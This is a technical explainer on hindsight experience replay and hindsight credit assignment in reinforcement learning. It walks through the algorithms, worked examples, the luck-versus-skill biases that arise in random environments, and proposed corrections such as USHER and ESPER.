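# Hindsight relabeling and hindsight credit assignment for agent trajectories

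## What does it mean to learn from a run in hindsight?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards, without being shown the right action. Hindsight methods are reinforcement learning techniques that train the agent with information available only after it has acted, such as where it ended up or whether it reached its goal. Researchers first developed them in the late 2010s for simulated robots and small test environments, and have since applied them to language-model agents, which browse websites, write code and call software tools over dozens of steps.

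At each step of a run, an agent observes its situation (the state), takes an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. The ordered record of these steps is the *trajectory*. The agent chooses actions according to its *policy*, $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to make some actions more probable and others less. For a language model, an action can be a single token (a word or a piece of one) or a whole reply with a tool call in it. The policy that produced a recorded trajectory is the *behavior policy*, and it often belongs to an older version of the agent or to a different agent.

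The agent's task is to make the *return* as large as possible on average. The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end, usually with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

$$Z_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for a little over a third of its full value. The value $V(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the average return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The *advantage* is the difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

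Suppose an agent at a fork succeeds 60% of the time after going left and 20% after going right, and chooses each direction half the time. Success gives a reward of 1, so the value of the fork is 0.4, and the advantage is +0.2 for left and −0.2 for right. If the agent then learns to go left 90% of the time, the value rises to 0.56 and the advantage of going left shrinks to 0.04. Going left still succeeds 60% of the time, but its advantage is smaller because advantage is measured relative to the agent's current policy.

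In many tasks the reward is *sparse*: zero almost everywhere, with perhaps a single 1 at the end of a successful run. This creates the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out how much each earlier action contributed to the outcome. A common test case is a room with a key and a locked door. The agent has to pick up the key, but may then wander for hundreds of moves before it opens the door and reaches the reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes credit assignment as estimating an action's influence on an outcome from experience, and separates this from behaving well. In its simplest example, the first move alone decides the result, so every later move is optimal but deserves no credit.

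### How standard methods assign credit

The most direct way to estimate the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is to collect the runs in which the agent did so and average the returns that followed. With enough runs, this Monte Carlo method gives the right answer whatever happened between the action and the return. But the estimate has high variance, because every random event after the action affects the return, including the agent's own later choices, and only more runs will reduce the noise. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) identifies another weakness, which is that a run counts only toward the actions it contains. For example, a run in which the agent went left adds nothing to the estimate for going right.

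Bootstrapping does not wait for the end of the run. The agent keeps an estimate of the value of each state, and after every step it moves the old state's estimate toward the reward it has just received plus the estimate for the new state. The size of the correction depends on the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If the estimates already put a high value on holding the key, the move that picks it up earns credit at once, long before the agent reaches the door. This introduces bias because the agent corrects one estimate using another. In the simplest version, credit travels back only one step per update. The usual remedy spreads each correction over the most recent steps, which favors whatever the agent did shortly before the reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues give a case where bootstrapping fails outright. Two actions lead to different places that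 look identical to the agent, and only one of those places leads to a reward. The learner gives both places the same intermediate value, so it cannot find out which action was right, though Monte Carlo averaging would eventually reveal it.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The update follows the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\Big],$$

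which makes each action the agent took more probable in proportion to the weight $A_t$, or less probable if the weight is negative. Everything then depends on where the weight comes from. REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, uses the return of the whole run as the weight for every action in it. Trainers commonly subtract a baseline, such as the average return. This cuts the noise without shifting the update on average, but, as Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, points out, it does nothing to tell one action in the run from another. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for tuning chat models, does make that distinction. It trains a second network to estimate values and uses bootstrapping to compute a separate advantage for each token.

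For a language model the second network is a burden. It is typically about as large as the model itself, and it must learn a value for every token from a reward that usually arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, to do without it. The model attempts the same question many times (64 in that work), and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. Run $i$ gets the score

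$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of runs in the group, and every token in the run gets that same score. If two runs out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each token of the successful runs scores about +1.7 and each token of the failed ones about −0.6. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the group has nothing to contribute. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models on mathematics with a variant of GRPO, therefore keeps only those groups that contain at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

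One score per run works reasonably well for a mathematical answer of a few thousand tokens, but agent runs are much longer. Zhang puts typical runs at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. With one score for the whole run, a single wrong tool call at turn 3 also lowers the score for dozens of sound actions after it. This makes the score noisy more than it makes it wrong. An action that has no effect is equally common in good and bad runs, so its rewards and penalties cancel over enough runs, but longer runs mean that more of them are needed. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task, though this is a rough scaling argument that no experiment has tested.

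In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) identify a second fault, this one in GRPO's baseline. GRPO compares every action with the average result from the start of the task. A shopping agent that has reached the right product page is in a far better position than it was at the start, but GRPO still measures its next click against the starting average. A careless click on that page can therefore get a high score if the purchase still goes through.

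### Two ways to use the outcome

All these methods use the result of a run once it is known. Hindsight methods differ in that they start from an outcome that has occurred and work back to the run that produced it, whereas a value function starts from an action and estimates the expected return. There are two main ways to work back from an outcome.

*Hindsight relabeling* keeps the trajectory but changes the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a beginner at hockey who shoots and misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns little from the shot except that it missed. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been a little further to the right. Hindsight experience replay therefore stores the shot a second time, as a successful attempt to hit the spot the puck reached, and trains a policy that takes the target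 as an input.

*Hindsight credit assignment* instead keeps the goal and reweights the actions. Suppose the player takes wrist shots half the time, but nine out of ten goals come from wrist shots, so the wrist shot deserves credit for the goals. Harutyunyan and colleagues measure this with a *hindsight ratio*, the probability of an action given the outcome divided by its probability under the policy. A ratio of 1 means the outcome carries no information about the action.

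Pignatelli and colleagues class both relabeling and reweighting as conditioning in hindsight, but note that the inventors of relabeling did not present it as a way to assign credit. Relabeling can turn almost any run into a success at something other than the original task, which helps only if practice at hitting other spots carries over to hitting the net. Reweighting keeps the net as the target, but it needs enough scored goals to show which shots produce them.

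### Rare, chancy and late outcomes

Three difficulties often travel together under the name of sparse reward, and each can occur without the others.

- **Few successes.** A combination lock opens on one setting in many thousands. Chance plays no part once someone has found the setting, since the same numbers open the lock every time, and at once. A single success is all the evidence anyone needs.
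- **Outcomes driven by chance.** Two card players of nearly equal skill finish a hand every few minutes, and each wins about half of them. Successes are plentiful and prompt, but any one of them is weak evidence that the winner played well.
- **Outcomes that arrive late.** A gardener plants bulbs in autumn and nearly all of them flower in spring. The result is common and dependable, and it takes half a year.

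Pignatelli and colleagues observe that the literature often confuses sparse rewards with delayed ones, and they separate the two. But they group rarity and chance together as reasons why actions have little influence on outcomes. That grouping is too broad for hindsight methods, because copying a single success works well for the lock, where success is rare, but poorly for the card game, where the success was partly due to luck.

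Delay can be measured in steps or in calendar time. The formulas above use steps, and Pignatelli and colleagues likewise define delay as the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome. They distinguish delays in which the agent still has work to do, as when it has the key but must find the door, from delays in which the result arrives late and the actions taken in the meantime matter little. In both cases, more steps mean more decisions among which to divide the credit.

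A long wait in calendar time is a different problem from a long sequence of steps. A coding agent may take 64 turns in a morning and then get its test results within minutes. Another agent may make one decision and wait half a year for the result. In the second case, there is little doubt about which action to credit, and discounting by the step would barely account for the wait. But no one can train on an outcome until it happens, and by then both the agent and the world may have changed.

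The following invented example, which later sections reuse, combines all of this in a single decision. An agent writes to prospective customers on behalf of a company, sending each one either a standard proposal (A) or a tailored one (B). Its policy picks each type half the time. Six months later, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the customer has signed a contract and 0 otherwise. Customers sign after 1% of standard proposals and 3% of tailored ones, so 2% of all proposals succeed.

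## How does hindsight experience replay use failed attempts?

Andrychowicz and colleagues developed hindsight experience replay (HER) at OpenAI for robot control, but the idea of learning about many goals from the same experience is older. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 work and calls HER the ubiquitous relabeling method for tasks with a pass-or-fail reward at the end.

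A bit-flipping puzzle shows why relabeling helps. The state is a row of $n$ zeros and ones, each action flips one of them, and the agent has to turn a random starting row into a random target row. It receives −1 after every step until the rows match. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, and a run of 40 flips visits at most 41 of them. An agent that never reaches the target receives only −1, so it cannot tell a good flip from a bad one. Bonuses for visiting new states do not help, because the agent already visits plenty of them and there are too many to cover. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that learns action values and picks the action with the highest value. DQN alone solved the puzzle for at most 13 bits, while DQN with HER solved it for up to 50.

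### The algorithm

With the goal $g$ as an input next to the state, the policy becomes $\pi(s,g)$ and the action value $Q(s,a,g)$, so that a single set of networks serves every goal. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a starting state and a goal, and let the agent act, with some random noise in its actions so that it explores.
2. Store every transition (state, action, reward, next state and goal) in the replay buffer, a large memory of past experience.
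3. Store extra copies of each transition in which a goal $g'$ that the run achieved replaces the original. Recompute the reward for $g'$ and leave the states and the action as they were.
4. Draw random batches from the buffer, with original and relabeled transitions mixed, and move each estimate $Q(s,a,g)$ toward the target

$$y = r(s',g) + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s',g), g\big),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $g$ is whichever goal the stored copy carries.

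The substitution is valid because the goal affects which action the agent picks but not what happens after that action. A push that moves a box three centimeters to the left does so whatever the goal was. However, changing the goal does change how likely the agent would have been to choose that push. HER therefore needs an *off-policy* algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. The learning target above can be used off-policy because it needs the record only for what followed the action $a$, and the next action comes from the current policy with the new goal. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO treat the recorded actions as samples from the current policy (or one very close to it), so they cannot use relabeled data as is.

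Many implementations don't store the extra copies. The program can instead replace the goal, with some probability, when it samples a transition from the buffer (Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez, 2021, *Hindsight Task Relabelling*).

### One failed run by hand

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 3 of a row of ten cells numbered 0 to 9. It can move left or right and has to reach cell 9. It makes four moves (right, left, right, right) and ends in cell 5. A move earns a reward of 0 if it lands on the goal and −1 otherwise.

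| Move | Goal 9 (original) | Goal 5 (where the run ended) | Goal 4 (passed on the way) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 → 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 → 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 → 5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

All four moves look equally bad under the original goal, but under goal 5 the last move succeeds, and bootstrapping carries its value back to the earlier moves. If we ignore discounting and end a run when it reaches its goal, moving right from cell 4 is worth 0. Moving right from cell 3 is worth −1, for one miss before the success. Moving left from cell 4 is worth −2, because it leads back to cell 3. The agent has therefore learned from a failed run that moving right is better than moving left in cell 4 when the goal is cell 5.

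The agent has not yet learned anything about cell 9. If it kept a table with separate entries for each goal, the entries for cell 9 would be no better than before. HER relies on the neural network to generalize. A network that has learned to go right for goals 4 and 5 will probably go right for goal 9 too, which would take the agent further on its next attempt and add cells 6 and 7 to the goals it has reached. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum. A NIPS 2017 reviewer of the paper pointed out that it depends on nearby goals requiring similar actions. If the goals are separate labels with no distance defined between them, practice at one carries over less well to another.

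### Which goal to substitute

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four rules for choosing the new goal:

- *Final* uses the state in which the run ended.
- *Future* draws $k$ states at random from those that the run reached after the transition in question.
- *Episode* draws $k$ states from anywhere in the same run, before or after.
- *Random* draws $k$ states from everything the agent has encountered in training.

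In the row of cells, the future rule can give the first move goal 3, 4 or 5, but the last move only goal 5. The episode rule might also give the last move goal 3, even though that move leads away from cell 3. The number $k$ sets how many relabeled copies each transition gets. With $k = 4$, the four moves become 20 stored transitions, only four of which keep the original goal.

On the robot tasks described below, the future rule with $k = 4$ or $k = 8$ worked best. Every rule except random performed nearly perfectly on two of the three tasks, but only future did on the third. Raising $k$ above 8 made results worse, because too few transitions in the buffer then had their original goals (one in nine at $k = 8$).

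The future rule chooses among later states with equal probability, although the agent can learn more from some than from others. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (Luu and Yoo, 2021) instead samples runs and goals more often when they have large temporal-difference errors, where the agent's estimates are furthest off. On four simulated robot tasks, this method needed 2.9 times fewer samples than plain HER.

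### The robot-arm experiments of 2017

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In *pushing*, the arm, with its fingers locked, had to move a box to a target on the table. In *sliding*, it had to hit a puck so that it stopped at a target beyond the arm's reach. In *pick-and-place*, the target was in the air, so the arm had to grasp the box and lift it. The goal was always a position for the object, and the reward was 0 if the object was close enough and −1 otherwise. A run counted as a success if the object finished within 7 centimeters of the target, or 20 for sliding.

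The underlying algorithm was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to estimate action values and another to output the action with the highest estimated value. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained for 200 epochs of 800 runs each and report success rates as learning curves averaged over five repetitions. DDPG alone solved none of the tasks, and DDPG with a bonus for rarely visited states made some progress only on sliding. DDPG with HER solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

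"Hindsight Experience Replay" then tested the pick-and-place policy on a physical robot, where the policy succeeded in two of five trials. It had trained on exact box positions and could not handle small errors in the camera's position estimates. After retraining with about a centimeter of random noise in its observations, it succeeded in all five trials, though five trials is a small test.

In the pick-and-place experiment, half of the training runs began from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. Without that state, the team at first could not train any policy for the task, but they later found that placing some of the targets on the table also worked. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the experiment without the favorable start, and HER on its own always failed. Relabeling cannot fix this, because when the gripper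 never lifts the box, the box only reaches positions on the table, and no substitute goal can turn such a run into an example of lifting.

When Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail reward with one based on the distance to the target, the arm failed every task, with or without HER. They suggest that such rewards penalize clumsy early moves, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all. HER still helped when they trained on a single fixed target, but the arm learned more slowly than with varied targets. They concluded that training on many goals helps even if only one matters. A NIPS reviewer doubted this because the two experiments measured success on different targets, and the fixed one may have been hard.

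Another reviewer worried that HER would rarely apply without much insight into the task. To teach a robot to kick a ball into a goal, someone would probably have to choose intermediate goals, such as reaching the ball and making contact with it. Older ways of rewarding partial progress might then work equally well. The distance-based rewards in the paper do not settle this, because the reviewer had a different kind of reward in mind.

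### What the method needs

HER requires a way to compute the achieved goal from any state, a reward function that can be evaluated for any state and goal, and an off-policy algorithm that can learn from old data. For a box on a table, the achieved goal is the box's position, and the reward depends on whether that position is close enough to the goal.

In other tasks, a run may have no single achieved goal to use as its new label. Matthews and colleagues give the example of washing the dishes, a goal that many different states satisfy, while any one of those states may also satisfy several other goals. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behavior, offers one way around this. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) shows that relabeling a run with its final state is a special case of this inference, in which the reward function gives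 an infinite penalty for ending in any other state. With a different reward function, the same inference can assign runs to tasks that have no target state.

The agent also has to know its goal, and Packer and colleagues studied agents that must infer it from a few attempts. If each transition is relabeled with its own substitute task, the attempts no longer share a task that the agent can infer. The researchers' method therefore relabels whole batches with the same task.

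The sales agent from the previous section meets the formal requirements for hindsight experience replay but gains little from it. A proposal either wins a contract or doesn't, so a failed attempt can only be relabeled as if the goal had been to get no contract.

### Hindsight policy gradients

Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Policy Gradients*, brought relabeling to methods that adjust the policy directly. Such methods assume that the actions came from the current policy pursuing the goal in question. When the goal changes from $g$ to $g'$, that is no longer true, and a correction called importance sampling makes up for it. The update multiplies a reward that arrives at step $t$ by

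$$\prod_{k<t} \frac{\pi(a_k|s_k,g')}{\pi(a_k|s_k,g)},$$

which measures how much more or less likely the agent would have been to act this way if it had been pursuing $g'$ all along. Goals that the run never reached earn no reward and drop out of the sum.

With this correction the estimate is right on average, but the product can become extremely small or large. If each action is two thirds as likely under the new goal, the weight is about 0.2 after four actions and less than two billionths after 50. If each action is one and a half times as likely, the weight after 50 actions is over 600 million. Rauber and colleagues found learning unstable in early experiments, probably for this reason. They switched to a version that divides each weight by the total across all runs in the batch. This introduces some bias, which fades as the batch grows, but greatly reduces noise.

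They tested a practical approximation of that version on bit puzzles, a grid of four rooms, the game Ms. Pac-Man and a simulated pushing task. Overall, the approximation learned from far fewer runs than the same method without hindsight, although the ordinary method also found excellent policies on a puzzle with eight bits. HER avoids the long product because its target uses only one step of experience, but it therefore relies on its own value estimates.

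### Imitating relabeled runs

Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), which Ghosh and colleagues introduced in 2021, drops both the reward and the value function. It treats every run as an expert demonstration of how to reach the states it reached. For a transition at step $t$ it picks a later state of the same run as the goal $g'$, and trains the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_t|s_t,g')\big].$$

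This is ordinary imitation learning, which tends to be stable and easy to run, but it copies detours as well as useful moves. In the row of cells, the relabeled run has cell 5 as its goal and moves from cell 4 twice, once left and once right. GCSL learns to make each move half the time, whereas HER gives moving left a value of −2 and moving right a value of 0.

Imitation also discards the original goal. In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) showed the harm this can do by applying ten updates before training that taught new agents to move right regardless of their goal. GCSL never recovered, because it relabeled each run to the right as a successful example of reaching some place on the right. HER with a DQN did not recover either.

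### Learning from the goal that was missed

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose GCSL with negative feedback (GCSL-NF), which scores every run against both the relabeled goal and the original one. A network estimates the probability that an action in a given state leads to a given goal. Training pushes this estimate toward 1 for the relabeled goal. For the original goal, training pushes it toward a score for how close the run's final state came to that goal, so a run that ended far away counts against its actions.

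The closeness score comes from a second network, which learns to recognize whether two states occurred within five steps of each other in the same run. Distance therefore roughly means travel time, so two points on opposite sides of a wall count as far apart even if they are only centimeters from each other.

GCSL-NF almost completely eliminated the bias toward moving right. In a navigation task with an obstacle, agents trained only on relabeled goals got stuck, those trained only on original goals improved slowly, and those trained on both did best. On a simplified pushing task, the puck finished 0.078 units from its target on average, against 0.306 for GCSL and 0.463 for HER with a DQN. On the simplest navigation task, HER did slightly better. The comparison with GCSL is more informative than the one with HER, because the HER agents in these tasks trained on a distance-based reward, the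 kind with which HER had failed on the robot arm in 2017. Zhang and colleagues also note that the negative signal does not identify why a run failed, so a gust of wind, a broken motor and a bad decision all count against the actions in the same way.

HER does keep the original goal in its buffer, but as long as the agent never reaches it, those copies contain only −1s. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, try to get more out of them by adding two terms to an off-policy algorithm with HER. One imitates relabeled runs, as GCSL does. The other concerns the original goal $g$. It takes $K$ goals $g'_k$ that the run visited, looks up what a slightly older copy of the policy, $\pi'$, would do in state $s$ to reach each of them, and averages:

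$$\pi_{\text{prior}}(a|s,g) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi'(a|s,g'_k).$$

Training then keeps the policy for $g$ close to this average, because the places a run visited may be stepping stones toward the place it missed. An agent that has never reached cell 9 can at least try what works for cells 4 and 5. This assumes that an agent can continue from a stepping stone equally well however it got there, which is plausible for moving around a room but less so where some moves are irreversible.

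Lei and colleagues tested the method on descendants of the 2017 tasks and on a simulated hand that has to reach a target pose. The success rates are percentages, and soft actor-critic (SAC) is a newer off-policy algorithm than DDPG:

| Method | Arm: reach | Arm: push | Arm: pick-and-place | Hand: reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 100 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| DDPG with HER | 100 | 10.2 | 15.3 | 23.4 |
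| SAC with HER | 100 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 17.6 |
| GCHR | 100 | 60.5 | 35.4 | 75.5 |

The term for the original goal contributed more to the gain than the imitation term. HER's scores are far below its near-perfect results of 2017, probably because the agent practiced less. An epoch was 800 whole runs in 2017, but only 2,000 single steps in the learning curves of Lei and colleagues, who studied how much an agent can learn from little data. For learning from little data, plain HER is now a baseline for newer methods to improve on, and pick-and-place remains hard even for the better method.

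### Every goal at once

By 2026, Matthews and colleagues were updating the agent on every goal after every step instead of choosing substitute goals. Doing this by relabeling is very slow, because 512 goals require 512 copies of each transition. Their network, LEO, takes only the state as input and outputs the action values for all goals in one pass. It ran 264 times as fast as relabeling with every goal, and was only 34% slower than learning from the original goal alone.

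Matthews and colleagues tested LEO on a version of Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for every run. Its goals range from collecting a piece of wood to standing next to the final boss. On the full set of 512 goals, LEO beat networks that take the goal as an input, but it did not beat them on a simpler version of the game with 136 goals. It did well on hard goals but fell behind on some easy ones, probably because the network has to produce outputs for every goal without receiving the agent's current goal as an input. When they used LEO to guide a second network that takes the goal as an input, the pair did well on both versions of the game.

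## Does relabeling mistake luck for skill?

When a puck bounces off another player's skate and lands in a corner of the rink, hindsight experience replay stores the shot as a successful way to reach that corner and doesn't record that the bounce was luck. This error did not occur with the simulated robot arms in the previous section because their physics is deterministic, so the same push from the same position always moves the box the same way.

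### The lucky jump

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments. On average, its updates pull the estimates toward the same targets as ordinary Q-learning (the method behind DQN), and correct estimates stay correct. The proof requires that every state be reachable from every other state and that the exploring agent have some chance of taking every action. Otherwise, some combinations of state, action and goal might never enter the replay buffer, leaving no experience to correct their estimates.

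Relabeling can mistake luck for skill when outcomes depend on chance. An action value should weight each outcome by its true probability, but relabeling chooses the new goal based on the outcome that occurred. The copies relabeled with a goal $g$ therefore overrepresent outcomes that led to $g$. This does no harm in a deterministic environment, where an action taken in a given state has only one possible next state.

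Blier and Ollivier also show how to turn any environment with finitely many states into a counterexample. They add an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there for the rest of the run. HER then overestimates the value of this action for every goal, in every state where the agent can still move.

Suppose there are 100 states and the goals are spread evenly over them. The jump reaches a named goal 1% of the time. Count only one step, ignore discounting, and let half of the updates use the original goal and half a relabeled one. With the original goal the jump succeeds 1% of the time. With a relabeled goal it succeeds every time, because the new goal is wherever the agent landed. The estimate settles at

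$$0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.505,$$

about 50 times the true value. With HER's usual $k = 4$, four updates in five use relabeled goals and the estimate rises to 0.802.

An error of this size changes what the agent does. Suppose the agent can also walk, walking is deterministic, and each step of delay multiplies the value of reaching the goal by 0.98. An agent that values the jump at 0.505 will jump whenever the goal is 35 or more steps away. It should never jump, because the jump is worth 0.01 and even the longest possible walk through 100 states is worth 0.14.

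In Blier and Ollivier's experiments, the agent moved through a four-dimensional space whose edges wrap around. When the agent could also jump to a random point, HER failed to learn the task, while Q-learning without relabeling succeeded. In six dimensions and without the jump, HER learned fastest and Q-learning without relabeling failed. Random noise disturbed every move in that test too, so HER can evidently learn despite some randomness. The jump is an extreme case because its destination depends entirely on chance.

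Schramm, Deng and colleagues (2022) call this fault survivorship bias in *USHER*. In their simplest test, a robot can take a long safe route or a short one through a square that disables it 75% of the time. Relabeled runs have goals beyond the square only if the robot got across, so HER learns that crossing works and picks the short route. Schramm and colleagues describe the resulting habit as running red lights, and HER did run red lights in a simulated traffic test.

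### Three attempts at a repair

Lanka and Wu (2018) proposed the earliest of these repairs in *ARCHER*, based on a different diagnosis. They argue that relabeled copies mislead because the policy would probably not have chosen the same actions if it had been pursuing the new goal. They therefore make hindsight rewards larger than real ones. If rewards are −1 for a miss and 0 for a success, for example, a miss might still earn −1 under the original goal but −0.5 under a relabeled one. This sped up learning on two simulated tasks, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target or flicks a spinner, and the opposite adjustment slowed it down. Plain HER caught up in some of the experiments.

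ARCHER does not address luck, and neither task tested for it. In the jump example, it makes the problem worse. If successes count as 1 under original goals and 2 under relabeled ones, the jump's estimate becomes 1.005, while an action that always succeeds gets 1.5. The jump looks 67% as good as the reliable action, up from about 50% under plain HER. Lanka and Wu's diagnosis is also doubtful, since off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that the current policy would not choose. The faster learning they measured may have another cause.

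USHER corrects the proportions directly. Its value network receives two goals, the one the policy was pursuing and the one that determines the reward, and relabeling changes only the second. Some of the reward goals come from the run, as in HER, and a share $\alpha$ comes from a random draw over all goals. Each transition then gets an importance weight. Leaving out its dependence on the policy's goal and on the number of steps remaining, the weight is

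$$W = \frac{p(g|s,a)}{\alpha\, p(g|s,a) + (1-\alpha)\, p(g|s')},$$

where $p(g|s,a)$ is the probability that relabeling would pick goal $g$ after this action, and $p(g|s')$ is the same probability once the next state $s'$ is known. If the next state made the goal much more likely, the transition is overrepresented and its weight is small.

For the jump, $p(g|s,a)$ is 0.01. Landing on the goal makes $p(g|s')$ equal to 1, and landing anywhere else makes it 0. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a hit gets a weight of about 0.02 and a miss gets a weight of 2. Hits make up 50.5% of the data, so their weighted share is $0.505 \times 0.0198 = 0.01$, which matches the jump's true probability of reaching the goal.

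In practice these probabilities are unknown, so the network has to estimate them with a second output. Very uneven weights also make training noisy, so Schramm and colleagues clip them to a range around 1. A range of about 0.77 to 1.3 worked best. Clipping lowers variance but brings back some of the bias, and a range this narrow would undo most of the correction in the jump example.

In tests, USHER learned the task with the freezing jump and waited at the red light. A simulated robot that throws a ball, with a 50% chance of wind on each run, succeeded 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. A physical robot that had to get around obstacles reached 6 of 10 goals with USHER and 4 of 10 with HER. That is too few trials to establish a difference, though the gap in simulation was larger (nearly 100% against about 50%). On the deterministic robot-arm tasks, the two methods did equally well.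 USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER. Its proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The throwing task violated that assumption because the wind stayed constant through each throw and the robot could not observe it, but USHER still did better than HER.

Blier and Ollivier's own fix does not use relabeling. In a noisy continuous space, the chance of coming within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a goal approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and ordinary learning gets no reward signal. They scale the reward up as the target shrinks, until it becomes an infinitely tall spike at a single point. Each state the agent visits reaches exactly one goal, so they can calculate the average contribution of this reward without waiting for the agent to receive it.

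At each step, the resulting algorithm, $\delta$-DQN, first raises the estimate for the goal that the agent has just achieved. It then draws another goal and updates the estimate for that goal by bootstrapping, with no reward. Luck doesn't bias the estimates because this draw is independent of the run. In the jump example (counting the reward on arrival), the first update raises the estimate for any given goal once in 100 jumps on average, and the second shrinks it equally often. The two updates balance when the estimate is 1 on the algorithm's scale, which corresponds to a success probability of 0.01.

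The drawback of drawing goals independently is higher variance, because most of the goals are unrelated to where the agent is. Value therefore spreads slowly from one state to the next. The network also has to output very large values near a goal and tiny ones elsewhere. $\delta$-DQN learned to move a robot arm to a point but could not learn to push a box, which HER learns easily, and it failed in wrap-around spaces of more than 15 dimensions. Schramm and colleagues saw its estimates grow without limit and then crash whenever a drawn goal fell nearby. USHER is the better compromise on the published tests, although these are few and most are simulations built to contain a trap.

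### Asking a policy for a high return

The same confusion of luck and skill affects methods that relabel runs with their return instead of the place they reached. Decision Transformer, the best-known example, trains a network to predict the next action from the history of the run so far and the return from the rest of the run. To use the policy, someone gives the network a high target return and takes the actions it predicts. Like goal-conditioned supervised learning, it needs no value function.

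Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write out what such a policy learns from unlimited data. If $\beta$ is the behavior policy and $R$ the requested return, the result is

$$\pi(a|s,R) = \beta(a|s)\,\frac{P(R|s,a)}{P(R|s)}.$$

Suppose an agent can take a sure payment of 1 or a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.1 and loses 2 otherwise. The gamble loses 1.3 on average. A policy conditioned on a return of 5 still always gambles, however much data it is trained on, because the sure payment never produces a 5 and so has zero probability given that return.

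Asking for 1 would fix this case, but someone has to know to ask for it, and sometimes no request works. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with illustrative numbers added, the behavior policy picks a good action 10% of the time and a bad action 90% of the time. The good action succeeds 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, so successful runs with each action make up 9% of all runs. A policy conditioned on success therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of runs, although always picking the good action would succeed in 90%.

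They also give conditions under which the method does work. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps, the requested return occurs in at least a share $p$ of the recorded runs, each transition departs from a deterministic rule with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the request drops by the amount of each reward received. The policy then falls short of the requested return by at most $\varepsilon(1/p + 2)H^2$, so with $\varepsilon = 0$ it achieves that return. The condition on $p$ can still be a problem, because single recorded runs have to achieve the full requested return. Return conditioning in general cannot join the good half of one run to the good half of another, as value-based methods can. In one of their deterministic examples, with runs of 20 steps, the only requests that lead to the right first action correspond to fewer than one run in ten billion.

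Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, conclude that the requests a policy trained this way can reliably fulfill are those that carry no information about the environment's randomness. If learning that a run met the request changes the odds of how the environment responded to each action, imitating such runs will not reliably reproduce the result. Requests for a high return usually carry such information.

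Their method, ESPER, sorts the recorded runs into clusters. One network assigns the clusters, and a second is trained to predict the next state from them. The first is trained to make the clusters useless for that prediction. ESPER then replaces each run's return with the average return of its cluster. In the gambling example, every gamble would be labeled −1.3, including those that paid 5. On a gambling task of their own, where the best possible score is 1, return conditioning scored −0.02 and ESPER scored 1.0. On a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, return conditioning scored 0.57 and ESPER scored 0.81. Giving return conditioning 20 times as much data did not improve its score. A standard value-based method scored 1.0 on the gambling task and 0.70 on 2048. ESPER needs a decent model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings.

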